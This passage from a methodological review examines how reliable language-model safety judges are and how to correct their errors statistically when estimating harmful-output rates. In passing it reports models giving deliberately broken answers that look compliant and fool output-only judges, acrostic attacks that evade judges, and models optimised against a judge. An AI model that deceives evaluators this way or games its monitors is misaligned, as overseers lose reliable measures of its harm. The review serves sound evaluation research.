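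In those 22 categories, the built-in evaluators were 72% accurate and Grok 89%, measured against GPT-5.2's verdicts. GPT-5.2 agreed with a human annotator on 93% of 200 responses. Erez and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about the success rate depends mainly on the type of attack and hardly at all on the tested model. But they calculate the width of each uncertainty interval from one accuracy figure per attack category. If that figure pools the three models, as it appears to, the widths would match across models even if the judge's errors differed.

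Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, tested seven safety judges on Chinese-language responses from four newer large models, including Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. On 35,508 responses to disguised requests, the judges caught 23% to 64% of the unsafe responses and flagged 3% to 69% of the safe ones. They did worst on acrostics, which hide the harmful content in the first characters of successive lines. No judge caught more than about 26% of the unsafe responses to either type of acrostic request.

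A judge whose errors depend only on the attack can still have different error rates for different models. Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.5 were relatively resistant to role-play attacks but vulnerable to acrostics, so acrostics probably make up a larger share of their unsafe responses. Suppose a judge catches 60% of unsafe role-play responses and 10% of unsafe acrostics, whichever model wrote them. If acrostics are half of one model's unsafe responses and a tenth of another's, with the rest being role-play, the judge will catch 35% of the first model's unsafe responses and 55% of the second's. As developers fix the obvious failures, the remaining ones may be those that judges miss most often.

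Most of the reference labels in this study came from other language models. One of these was made by DeepSeek, as was one of the tested models. Experts checked a random 20% of the responses on which the three reference models agreed, and larger shares of the rest. The published records include the name of the tested model for each response, so other researchers could calculate every judge's error rates for each tested model.

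### Similar models make similar mistakes

A judge's errors may depend on the model being tested because language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In a second collection of 349 models, pairs that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors in both collections, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

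Kim and colleagues then had one model mark the others, using its own answers as the key. It overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The overrating was often greater for models from the same company as the judge. It underrated models more accurate than itself. Kim and colleagues recommend checking the error rates of every pair of judge and tested model against correct answers.

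*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84, and the relationship remained significant after controlling for the tested model's accuracy.

Neither result measures errors about harm. A judge can recognise a refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent without knowing how to make one. Shared mistakes matter more when the verdict depends on knowledge. A model that doesn't recognise a coded insult may repeat it to a user, and a judge built on a similar model may miss it too. If scorers count instructions as harmful only when they would work, a judge may also wrongly mark a false recipe as harmful because it makes the same chemistry mistake as the tested model. Both kinds of correlated error are plausible, but the multiple-choice results don't show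 how common they are.

### Do judges go easy on their own family?

Several studies have found that judges favour their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared rankings of answers to medical questions and found that every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. The comparison with outside judges is needed because a judge may prefer its own answer simply because that answer is better. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the effect by only about 8%, so hiding the names does little to prevent this bias.

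Only some judges favour their own answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for answer quality and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than their quality warranted. The bias was about as large as the 0.02 difference between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which is enough to change the order of two models with similar scores. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews further studies in which judges favour models from their own family or models that behave like them.

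A judge's bias when comparing the quality of answers is a poor measure of its leniency about harm. When a judge picks the better of two answers, a slight bias can decide every close comparison. In a safety test, most responses are clear refusals, so a slight bias changes the verdict only on responses near the cut-off. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) is more relevant because it reports that models are most lenient toward their own work when that work is incorrect code or a harmful action on a computer.

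However, *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of risks to children in conversations with models, compared the failure rates that different judges assigned to each model and found no strong tendency for judges to assign lower rates to models from their own family. The possible exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also agreed least with human annotators. This makes a large bias less likely, but comparing failure rates can't fully separate a judge's leniency from real differences in safety.

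*MHSafeEval* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judge the same responses from eight models acting as mental-health counsellors. The judges agreed on whether a response was harmful for 62% of Gemini 2.5's responses, 60% of GPT-3.5's and 41% of Llama 3.1's. These figures are a weak test of self-preference. The paper argues that self-preference would have produced higher agreement on OpenAI's models, but if GPT-4o-mini were lenient towards GPT models, it would probably disagree with Gemini more often about them.

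The agreement figures show that the verdicts are unreliable. Whenever two judges disagree, one of them must be wrong, so 41% agreement on Llama 3.1 means their error rates on that model add up to at least 59%. Agreement ranges from 41% to 62% across the tested models, but this doesn't prove that either judge's missed-harm or false-alarm rate varies by model, because agreement also depends on how often each model's responses are harmful.

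### Unfamiliar ways of writing

A judge trained on the responses of older models may do worse on those of newer ones. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to a maths problem, using three base models and three training methods. The training answers came from older, weaker models such as Gemma 2. On answers from newer, stronger models such as Gemma 3, the judges' accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

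Part of that drop could arise because stronger models' wrong answers are harder to spot. Retraining the judge gives a cleaner comparison because both versions are tested on the same new answers. Singh and colleagues trained judges on newer models' answers, and these judges scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher on such answers than judges trained on older models' answers. The judges trained on newer models' answers also did fairly well on older models' answers.

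The size of this effect may not carry over from maths to harm, because maths answers are right or wrong while harm is judged against a written standard. The concern still applies, because many safety judges are classifiers trained on a fixed collection of responses. One example is the HarmBench classifier, which is built on Llama 2.

The clearest evidence about style in safety testing concerns refusals. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that accept audio, people labeled 500 responses without knowing which model wrote them or what the judge decided. The judge missed 3 of 186 harmful responses but flagged 43 of 314 harmless ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal, then added harmless material on the same subject, such as why the request was dangerous or how to prevent the harm. OpenAI Moderation's false alarms on refusals that mentioned bombs look like the same kind of error.

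Explaining refusals can therefore make a model look less safe. Suppose two models each give harmful responses 1% of the time and refuse the rest of the time, but one explains half of its refusals and the other explains a tenth. If the judge flags every harmful response but also wrongly flags 10% of explained refusals, the measured rates will be about 6% and 2%. Training a model to explain its refusals more fully could raise its measured rate without making it more harmful.

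### Answers that sound harmful but do not work

Some models respond to a harmful request with an answer that looks compliant but contains deliberate errors. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* found that such answers fooled every tested judge that read only the model's output. The rate of these answers varied unpredictably between models, even within one family, and more capable models wrote more convincing ones. Simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations could detect the dishonesty, but an evaluator needs access to those activations to use them.

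*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) examines 154 answers from models that had chosen this dishonest option over refusing. Five evaluation methods, all using Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, classified between 57% and 96% of the answers as successful attacks, with StrongREJECT's method the highest. Letting the judge search the web barely helped, and a new method that checks each step of an answer still classified 42% as successful. Nobody separately confirmed that every answer was wrong, so some of these verdicts may have been correct.

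In another test, the researchers reordered the steps of ordinary how-to guides so that they could not work. StrongREJECT's method changed its verdict on only 1.5% of the guides it had first accepted. A simpler judge prompt changed its verdict on 72%, but it also did so on 27% when the new order was still valid, so part of its apparent skill at detecting bad orders was inconsistency.

Whether a judge is wrong to flag a useless answer depends on the standard the human scorers use. Under the rule in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which counts intent to comply, a judge that flags a deliberately wrong recipe is correct. If the standard counts only instructions that work as harmful, the same flag is a false positive, and the judge will overstate the harmful-output rate of models that often answer this way. An evaluator therefore needs to decide how to score useless answers, and write that rule down,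 before comparing models.

### Where judges and people agree

Some studies find close agreement between judges and people across several tested models. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested five models with requests in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. The judge was a Claude model, and none of the tested models came from Anthropic. Without seeing the judge's verdicts, a person labelled 185 responses from a sample with extra unsafe outcomes. The person and the judge agreed closely on unsafe compliance (Cohen's kappa 0.86), and the paper describes the judge's reliability as stable across the languages.

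This is good evidence that a capable judge with a clear task can do much better than chance on several models. It doesn't show whether the judge's errors differ between those models, because 185 responses is an average of only 37 per model. If 20 of a model's 37 responses were harmful and the judge caught them all, its true miss rate on that model's harmful responses could still be as high as 14%, the exact 95% upper bound.

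Error rates also differ widely between judges. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 language models as judges of conversations with AI companions and found false-alarm rates from 3% to 90%. A high agreement figure for one judge is therefore weak evidence of another judge's quality.

Judges can make mistakes even on clear-cut cases. In the human audit from *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, 132 responses were plainly safe or plainly harmful. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of them (about 78%) and Llama Guard on 102 (about 77%). Both would probably do better on ordinary responses, because the audit over-sampled cases where judges disagreed.

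### What agreement figures leave open when harm is rare

The HarmBench classifier agreed with the annotator on 97% of the 1,040 responses that Wan and colleagues labelled, but it missed 21 of the 48 harmful ones. When harm is rare, overall agreement mostly measures how well a judge recognises refusals.

Published error rates can also have the wrong denominator. Said and Sani report a false-positive rate of 3.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.6%, but divide both by all 270 human-labelled responses. The paper's other figures imply that about 194 of these were harmful and 76 harmless. The judge therefore missed about 13% of the harmful responses (26) and wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless ones (10), which is more than three times the published false-positive rate.

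Finding out whether error rates differ between two models takes far more human scores than most validation studies collect. Suppose a judge misses 10% of one model's harmful responses and 30% of another's. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 62 harmful responses from each model. If 1% of responses are harmful, people would have to read about 6,200 randomly chosen responses per model to find them. Detecting a difference between false-alarm rates of 1% and 2% takes about 2,300 harmless responses per model.

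Stronger attacks would produce harmful responses faster, but the judge's measured error rates would then apply to responses to those attacks. A judge that classifies those responses accurately may still miss harmful responses to ordinary prompts.

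## Which assumptions fail when the judge depends on the tested model?

The AIPW estimate stays unbiased even if the judge treats models differently, for example by missing half of the harmful responses from its own family, because the judge's predictions cancel out of the estimator's expected value. This requires only that each prediction is made before the human scores that correct it, that every response has a known and positive probability of being scored by a human, and that the human scores are of the tested model's own responses.

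Chen and colleagues prove that, under uniform sampling, the estimate is unbiased in samples of any size, whatever the judge's error rates. The difference between two models' estimates is therefore unbiased, even if the judge is biased towards one of them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that prediction-powered tests kept their intended false-positive rate on real judge data.

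A judge biased for or against the tested model can still make the estimate very imprecise. It also biases methods that use a calibration from another model instead of human scores of the tested model's outputs.

### A judge that misses most of the harm

In the running example, the judge catches 90 of the 100 harmful responses among 10,000. Suppose another model has the same 1% harmful rate and the judge again raises 198 false alarms, but it catches only 30 of the harmful responses. This might happen if developers had trained the model against that judge, because training would mostly remove the kinds of harm the judge detects. The judge would flag 228 responses and miss 70 harmful ones among the other 9,772.

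People score all 228 flagged responses and 272 randomly chosen unflagged ones. The estimate is still right on average, but its standard error is 0.50 percentage points, compared with 0.23 for the original judge under the same policy. Scoring 500 responses chosen at random, without the judge, would give 0.45. Using this judge makes the estimate less precise because almost half of the human scores go to a group that contains less than a third of the harm.

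A typical study finds two of the 70 missed harms, each weighted to represent about 36 responses, and estimates a rate of 1.02%. But about 14% of studies find none and estimate 0.30%. The normal 95% interval for the pool's rate then runs from about 0.2% to 0.4%, far below the true 1%. The exact bound from the discussion of rare failures would give 0.30% to 1.37% for these 10,000 responses, which includes the true rate.

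If the evaluator knew the judge's error rates on this model, the best split would be about 43 flagged and 457 unflagged readings, with a standard error of 0.40. The best split for the original model, 150 flagged and 350 unflagged, gives a standard error of 0.45 here. A judge this weak therefore helps little however the evaluator uses it, but keeping plenty of unflagged readings prevents it from increasing the standard error much.

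A small pilot provides only weak evidence of the problem. People reading the first 100 unflagged outputs would have about a 50% chance of finding at least one missed harm with this model and a 10% chance with the original one.

A judge also tends to save fewer human scores when the goal is to compare two versions of a model than when it is to estimate one rate. Jiapeng Li explains in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) that two versions usually succeed and fail on much the same tasks, which leaves few differences for the judge to predict. When estimating one rate, the original judge makes each uniformly sampled human score worth up to 1.38 scores used without the judge, a gain of 0.38. In a comparison, this gain is multiplied by (1 − r)/(1 − s), where r is the correlation between the two versions' human scores and s is the correlation between the judge's errors on them. This assumes equal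 variances and a judge that treats both versions alike. With r = 0.5 and s = 0, the gain falls to 0.19. In Li's data on AI agents, using the judge narrowed the interval for a difference by just 5% when 80 tasks had reference labels.

### Carrying error rates from one model to another

Evaluators who have already checked a judge on model A would like to reuse that work on model B. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It solves the formula for the judge's average rate to find the true rate:

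estimated rate = (judge's rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless responses at the same rate. In the running example it is 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88, and the corrected rate is (2.88% − 2%) / 0.88, or 1%.

The two error rates come from a calibration set that both people and the judge have scored. Lee and colleagues' confidence interval accounts for uncertainty in these rates and in the judge's overall rate. In their simulations, with a judge that correctly labeled 90% of one class and mislabeled 30% of the other, the interval's coverage stayed close to 95% across the whole range of true rates.

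The correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both models. Suppose it has a true-positive rate of 90% on model A but 30% on model B, with a false-positive rate of 2% on both. If B's true rate is 1%, the judge flags 2.28% of its responses. With A's error rates, the corrected rate is

(2.28% − 2%) / 0.88 = 0.32%.

More data from B, or a larger calibration set from A, would only make the interval around 0.32% narrower.

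Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the bias for any pair of models. In the notation used here, with θ for B's true rate, it is

[θ × (change in true-positive rate) + (1 − θ) × (change in false-positive rate)] / J,

where each change is B's rate minus A's, and J is A's. For the example this is 0.01 × (−0.60) / 0.88, or −0.68 percentage points.

When harm is rare, changes in the judge's false-positive rate matter far more than changes in the share of harm it catches. If the judge caught 90% of harm from both models but wrongly flagged 3% of B's harmless responses instead of 2%, B's corrected rate would be 2.1%. This one-point change causes a bigger error than a 60-point fall in the share of harm caught. A model that explains its refusals more fully could easily produce such a change.

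When harm is rare, the correction is also imprecise, even if its assumption holds. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing the calibration scores between the two classes. With 500 scores in the running example, the rule assigns about 470 to harmless responses and 30 to harmful ones. The standard error would still be about 0.75 points, compared with 0.45 for 500 human scores of randomly chosen responses from the tested model. On Chatbot Arena, Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges would beat human scores alone by this measure, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. The method's main advantage is that one calibration can serve many models, and this advantage is lost when the judge depends on the model.

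### When a borrowed correction reverses the result

Fiedler compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions with known answers. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it was sound. Fiedler then corrected for the judges' errors using error rates measured only on Qwen's answers, as if Qwen were the current model and Gemma a challenger whose answers nobody had labelled.

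| Biology questions, Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | +4.8 points |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Each model corrected with its own error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, each model's own labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

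The judges' raw verdicts ranked the two models in the wrong order, and correcting them with borrowed error rates made the error about twice as large. With both judges, the corrected 95% interval for the difference between the models was entirely below zero, which wrongly ruled out the correct order. The judges were much less accurate on Gemma, where their J values were 0.09 and 0.18, than on Qwen, where they were 0.38 and 0.53. Using each model's own error rates gave intervals that no longer ruled out the correct order, but they were about 100 points wide because the formula divides by J, which was close to zero for Gemma.

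Prediction-powered inference with labels from each model got the direction of the gap right but overstated its size. Three of its four intervals, counting versions with twice as many labels, missed the true difference. Fiedler links this to the judges' poor quality. A poor judge alone doesn't bias that estimator, so an unrepresentative set of labelled questions is a likelier cause. The labels for all four intervals came from the same third of the questions, so the three misses are closer to one piece of evidence than three.

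Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between them, with intervals. A clear difference is a good reason not to share a calibration, but the lack of one isn't enough to justify sharing. On the maths questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero. The two models were only 0.3 points apart, yet the borrowed correction put Gemma 8.9 or 5.7 points behind, again with intervals that excluded zero.

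Jiapeng Li found a similar problem with successive versions of coding agents, where running the code's tests showed which attempts had succeeded. Correcting the new version's score with the judge's error rates on the old version raised the error in the estimated difference from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Part of that increase is noise, because the correction also divides sampling error by J. But Li derives the same bias formula as Fiedler, which explains why the problem is worst when the two versions are close. When the true difference is small, the correction has little bias to remove, but dividing by J still magnifies any change in the judge's errors.

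*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) traces this problem to epidemiology, where a test whose error rates differ between groups biases the comparison of those groups, however accurate it is overall. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) states that its method for comparing two models with judge labels requires the judge to be equally accurate on both.

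### Which changes each correction survives

An evaluator can also carry calibrated predictions from A to B instead of error rates. On model A, 31.25% of flagged responses and 0.1% of unflagged ones are harmful, so the evaluator assigns each of B's responses the probability that matches its flag and averages them. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) uses a more flexible version, fitting a rising curve that converts a graded judge score into the expected reference score.

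The table applies both methods to three invented versions of model B, with A's calibration known exactly.

| How B differs from A | True rate of B | Judge's raw rate | Using A's error rates | Using A's calibrated predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is four times as common, with the same judge error rates | 4.0% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| Twice as many flags, with the same harmful share among flagged and among unflagged responses | 1.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% | 1.9% |
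| The judge catches 30% of the harm instead of 90% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.32% | 0.81% |

Error-rate correction stays valid when the harm rate changes, provided the judge flags harmful and harmless responses at the same rates as before. Calibrated predictions stay valid when the share of flagged responses changes, provided flagged and unflagged responses are each as likely to be harmful as before. Neither method is valid under the change in the last row. Calibrated predictions do better there only because B happens to have the same true rate as A.

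Landesberg and Narayan tested the first kind of change on 9,999 human preferences between chatbot answers. When the calibration set had the same balance of outcomes as the test set, their method gave intervals about nine times narrower than error-rate correction did. When they changed the share of one outcome in the calibration set from about 50% to 30% or 70%, their method was off by about 14 points, while error-rate correction stayed within one point on average. They acknowledge this as an advantage of error-rate correction.

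Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is also biased when the labelled and unlabelled responses have different true rates. This criticism applies when an evaluator takes the labelled responses from an old dataset, but not when people score a random sample of the responses that the estimate covers, because the two sets then differ only by chance. AIPW with the tested model's own human scores gives the right answer on average in all three rows.

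### Testing whether a calibration carries over

Landesberg and Narayan test whether a calibration fitted on another model holds for each new one. They collect about 50 to 200 reference labels for the new model, subtract the prediction from each label, and test whether the average difference is zero. They call this a transport test. If a model fails, the evaluator should recalibrate on that model or decline to report its rate.

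In the main experiment, five language-model configurations answered 4,961 prompts. GPT-5 supplied the reference labels in place of people, and a much cheaper model acted as the judge. A calibration from the base configuration passed the test when applied to a copy with a different random seed, a larger model and a version with a changed system prompt. It failed for a configuration that gave deliberately unhelpful answers, which the calibrated judge overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate coding test, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own answers by 0.065.

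The test works well for large errors in common outcomes but has little power when harm is rare. In the last row of the table above, the calibrated predictions are 0.19 points too low. With 200 randomly chosen human scores, the average difference has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the test would almost always miss this error. Detecting it reliably would take more than 20,000 scores, twice as many as there are responses. The test would miss even the 2.2-point error in the first row about half the time.

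An evaluator who has human scores from the new model can use them to correct the estimate. Landesberg and Narayan's recommended estimator does this by adding the average difference between human scores and predictions to the average prediction. They point to AIPW for cases where responses have unequal probabilities of being scored. They warn that after a failed test, such a correction fixes only the mean and may leave errors within subgroups. A harmful-output rate is a mean, so this warning applies to breakdowns by language or topic rather than to the overall rate. Correcting every time is safer than correcting only after a failed test, because the estimate for a model that passes can still be badly biased.

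### Putting limits on the judge's error rates

Evaluators can use a rough idea of a judge's error rates without treating it as exact. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together. It chooses the values that make the observed human scores and judge verdicts most probable, while keeping each error rate within a stated range. When there are few human scores, these ranges prevent the fit from producing implausible error rates.

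Shen and colleagues prove that if an evaluator fixes the judge's error rates at slightly wrong values, the estimate has a bias that doesn't shrink with more data. Equal errors in the true-positive and false-positive rates bias the estimate in the ratio θ to 1 − θ, where θ is the true harmful-output rate. When θ is 1%, a one-point error in the false-positive rate therefore causes as much bias as a 99-point error in the true-positive rate. An evaluator who borrows limits on these rates from another model should make the false-positive range especially wide.

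In their experiments, Shen and colleagues calculated the ranges from human scores of the tested model itself, which avoided borrowing. When they estimated how often Alpaca-7B gave unsafe responses, the method reduced the mean squared error by about 9% compared with methods such as tuned prediction-powered inference. A version that fitted separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by more than 30% when labels were scarce.

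This approach still works when the judge depends on the tested model, but it doesn't guarantee an unbiased estimate. The ranges are 75% intervals, so each will miss the true error rate fairly often. They also come from the same human scores as the estimate, which the theory doesn't cover. The results concern average error, not how often a confidence interval contains the true rate. AIPW is a better basis for a safety claim, while the constrained method may suit an internal estimate based on very few human scores.

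### Guessed scoring probabilities and retuned judges

Mistakes in the scoring probabilities also matter more when the judge depends on the tested model. When the probabilities are a guess, the estimate's bias is the error in the probabilities multiplied by the error in the predictions. Suppose two models both have a true harmful-output rate of 1.00%, and an evaluator uses model A's calibrated predictions for both. The evaluator has lost the log of scoring probabilities and assumes that people scored one in 20 unflagged responses, when they really scored one in 40. The estimate for model A still averages 1.00% because its predictions are correct. The estimate for the other model, whose harm the judge mostly misses, averages 0.70%.

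If the evaluator can't recover the probabilities by counting the scored responses in each group, the remedy is to draw a new random sample and use the old scores only to improve the predictions.

Evaluators often respond to a judge's mistakes by rewriting its prompt or moving its cut-off. This is a good idea, but if they correct the new verdicts with the human scores that guided those changes, they are using the same data both to tune the judge and to measure its error. The same problem arises with a trained classifier.

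Cross-fitting is much harder when a person rewrites the judge's prompt, because that person can't forget the scores they have already seen from other groups. A simpler solution is to finish tuning the judge, freeze it, and then have people score a new random sample.

### Scorers who see the judge's verdict

The judge can also bias the human scores if raters see its output. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to label the themes in quotations from community discussions, some with labels suggested by a language model and others unaided. People who saw suggestions often adopted them, which significantly changed the overall distribution of labels. Most of the groups with suggestions also felt more confident. When the assisted labels were used to evaluate the language model, its measured performance rose significantly.

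These were subjective tasks with several plausible answers, so the effect may be smaller for a plain refusal. It is probably largest for the borderline responses where an evaluator most needs an independent opinion. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) warns that errors compound when evaluators use such labels to calibrate a judge.

If scorers adopt the judge's verdict in half of the cases where they would otherwise disagree, the AIPW estimate of the harmful-output rate moves halfway from the true rate to the judge's raw rate. In the original running example, the estimate would average 1.94% instead of 1%.

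If scorers examine flagged responses carefully but skim the others, they may defer to the judge only when it labels a response harmless. If they overlook half of the harm that the judge missed, the estimate would average 0.95% for the original model, with ten missed harms, and 0.65% for the model with 70. The human scores would then depend on the tested model in the same way as the judge's verdicts.

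The remedy is to hide the verdict from scorers and mix flagged and unflagged responses so that they can't guess it from the batch. If scorers have already seen the verdicts, blind second readings of a random sample will show how much they deferred. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests measuring the effect by comparing fully manual labels with labels people produced by checking a model's labels, and planting some wrong machine labels to see whether people notice. Planted errors are a useful test of attention, but those readings should stay out of the estimate.

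### A model that changes during the campaign

Many evaluators reach the tested model through a company's online service, and the company may update the model without notice. Suppose the first 6,000 responses come from a version with a 1% harmful-output rate and the next 4,000 from a version with a 0.4% rate. If evaluators select responses from both versions for human scoring with known probabilities, AIPW correctly estimates the average rate, 0.76%, but this is not the rate of either version. If people scored only early responses, the later ones had no chance of selection, so the human scores cannot correct the judge's errors on the new version.

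The evaluator should record the model version with every response and estimate a separate rate for each version. Sending the same set of prompts at regular intervals can help detect an unannounced change to the model. But if the judge starts flagging more of the responses, the judge may have changed instead of the tested model.

*Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, 2026) separates the two possibilities with an anchor set, a fixed collection of responses that people have already scored. The current judge regularly rescores these responses. Because the responses and their human scores are fixed, a lasting shift in the judge's scores on them must come from the judge. The method uses the same kind of betting argument as a confidence sequence, so the evaluator can check for a shift after every response. It correctly identified a switch between two Gemini judges in all 60 runs. Repeating an ordinary significance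 test as each score arrives, a common alternative, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

An anchor set can't show that the judge is accurate on a new version of the tested model. The set contains only past responses, so the judge's scores on it remain stable even if the new version writes harmful responses that the judge has never been able to recognise.

Updating the judge is a much less serious problem for AIPW than updating the model. The evaluator can use the old judge's predictions for some responses and the new judge's for others, provided each response's prediction and scoring probability are fixed before its human score is collected. The estimate remains unbiased, although its precision may change.

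### An attacker rewarded by the judge

Automated attackers often use the judge's verdict to decide which prompts to keep and develop. This rewards them for anything the judge flags, including harmless responses. They also abandon prompts that produce harmful responses the judge fails to flag.

In an extreme invented case, an attacker sends 10,000 prompts to the model whose harm the judge mostly misses and keeps the 228 that produce a flagged response. Only 30 of these responses, or 13%, are actually harmful. The attacker then writes the same number of variations on each of the 228 prompts, and each variation gets the same kind of response as its original. In this second round, the success rate measured with the judge is 100%, although the true rate is 13%.

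If people score a sample of second-round responses selected with known probabilities, AIPW corrects the estimate from 100% to 13%. That is the right rate for the second-round prompts, but the model's rate on the original prompts is 1%. The 13% also understates what a capable attacker could achieve, because an attacker rewarded for real harm would have kept the 100 prompts that produced it and reached 100% in the second round. Human scores collected afterwards can't restore the prompts that the judge's scores led the attacker to abandon.

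The same process can happen over a longer period when developers train a model against a judge. Jiapeng Li cites earlier work showing that optimising a model against a fixed automated reward eventually lowers true quality while the measured reward keeps rising.

Evaluators can watch for this by having people score a random sample of flags throughout the campaign. A falling share of correct flags suggests that the attacker is learning to exploit the judge. Rewarding the attacker only for flags that people confirm would remove the reward for false alarms, but it wouldn't reward harm that the judge misses. To reward that harm, evaluators would also need to have people score some unflagged responses and report any harmful ones to the attacker as successes.

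### Conditions, failures and repairs

| Condition | What breaks it | Effect | How to check | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The study finds enough missed harms for a normal interval | A model trained against the judge, or harm the judge can't recognise | Unbiased but imprecise estimate; some intervals far too low and narrow | Count the missed harms in a random sample of unflagged responses | Read more unflagged responses and use an exact bound |
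| The calibration describes the tested model | Error rates or predictions borrowed from another model | Bias that more data won't remove | Compare judge errors across models, though small samples show little | Correct with human scores from the tested model |
| The evaluator knows every scoring probability, and none is zero | A lost log, or reviewers choosing what to read | Bias wherever the predictions are also wrong | Compare the log with the number of responses scored in each group | Draw a new random sample with logged probabilities |
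| Each prediction is independent of the human score that corrects it | A judge retuned on the same scores | Too small a correction and too narrow an interval | Compare the judge's accuracy on old and new scores | Freeze the judge and collect new scores, or cross-fit |
| People score independently of the judge | Scorers who see or can guess the verdict | Estimate pulled towards the judge's rate | Blind second readings | Hide verdicts and mix the batches |
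| All responses come from one version of the model | An update during the campaign | An average over versions | Record versions and repeat a fixed set of prompts | Estimate each version separately |
| The prompts represent the stated pool | An attacker rewarded by the judge | A correct rate for the campaign's prompts only | Track the share of flags that people confirm | Draw separate prompts from the pool |
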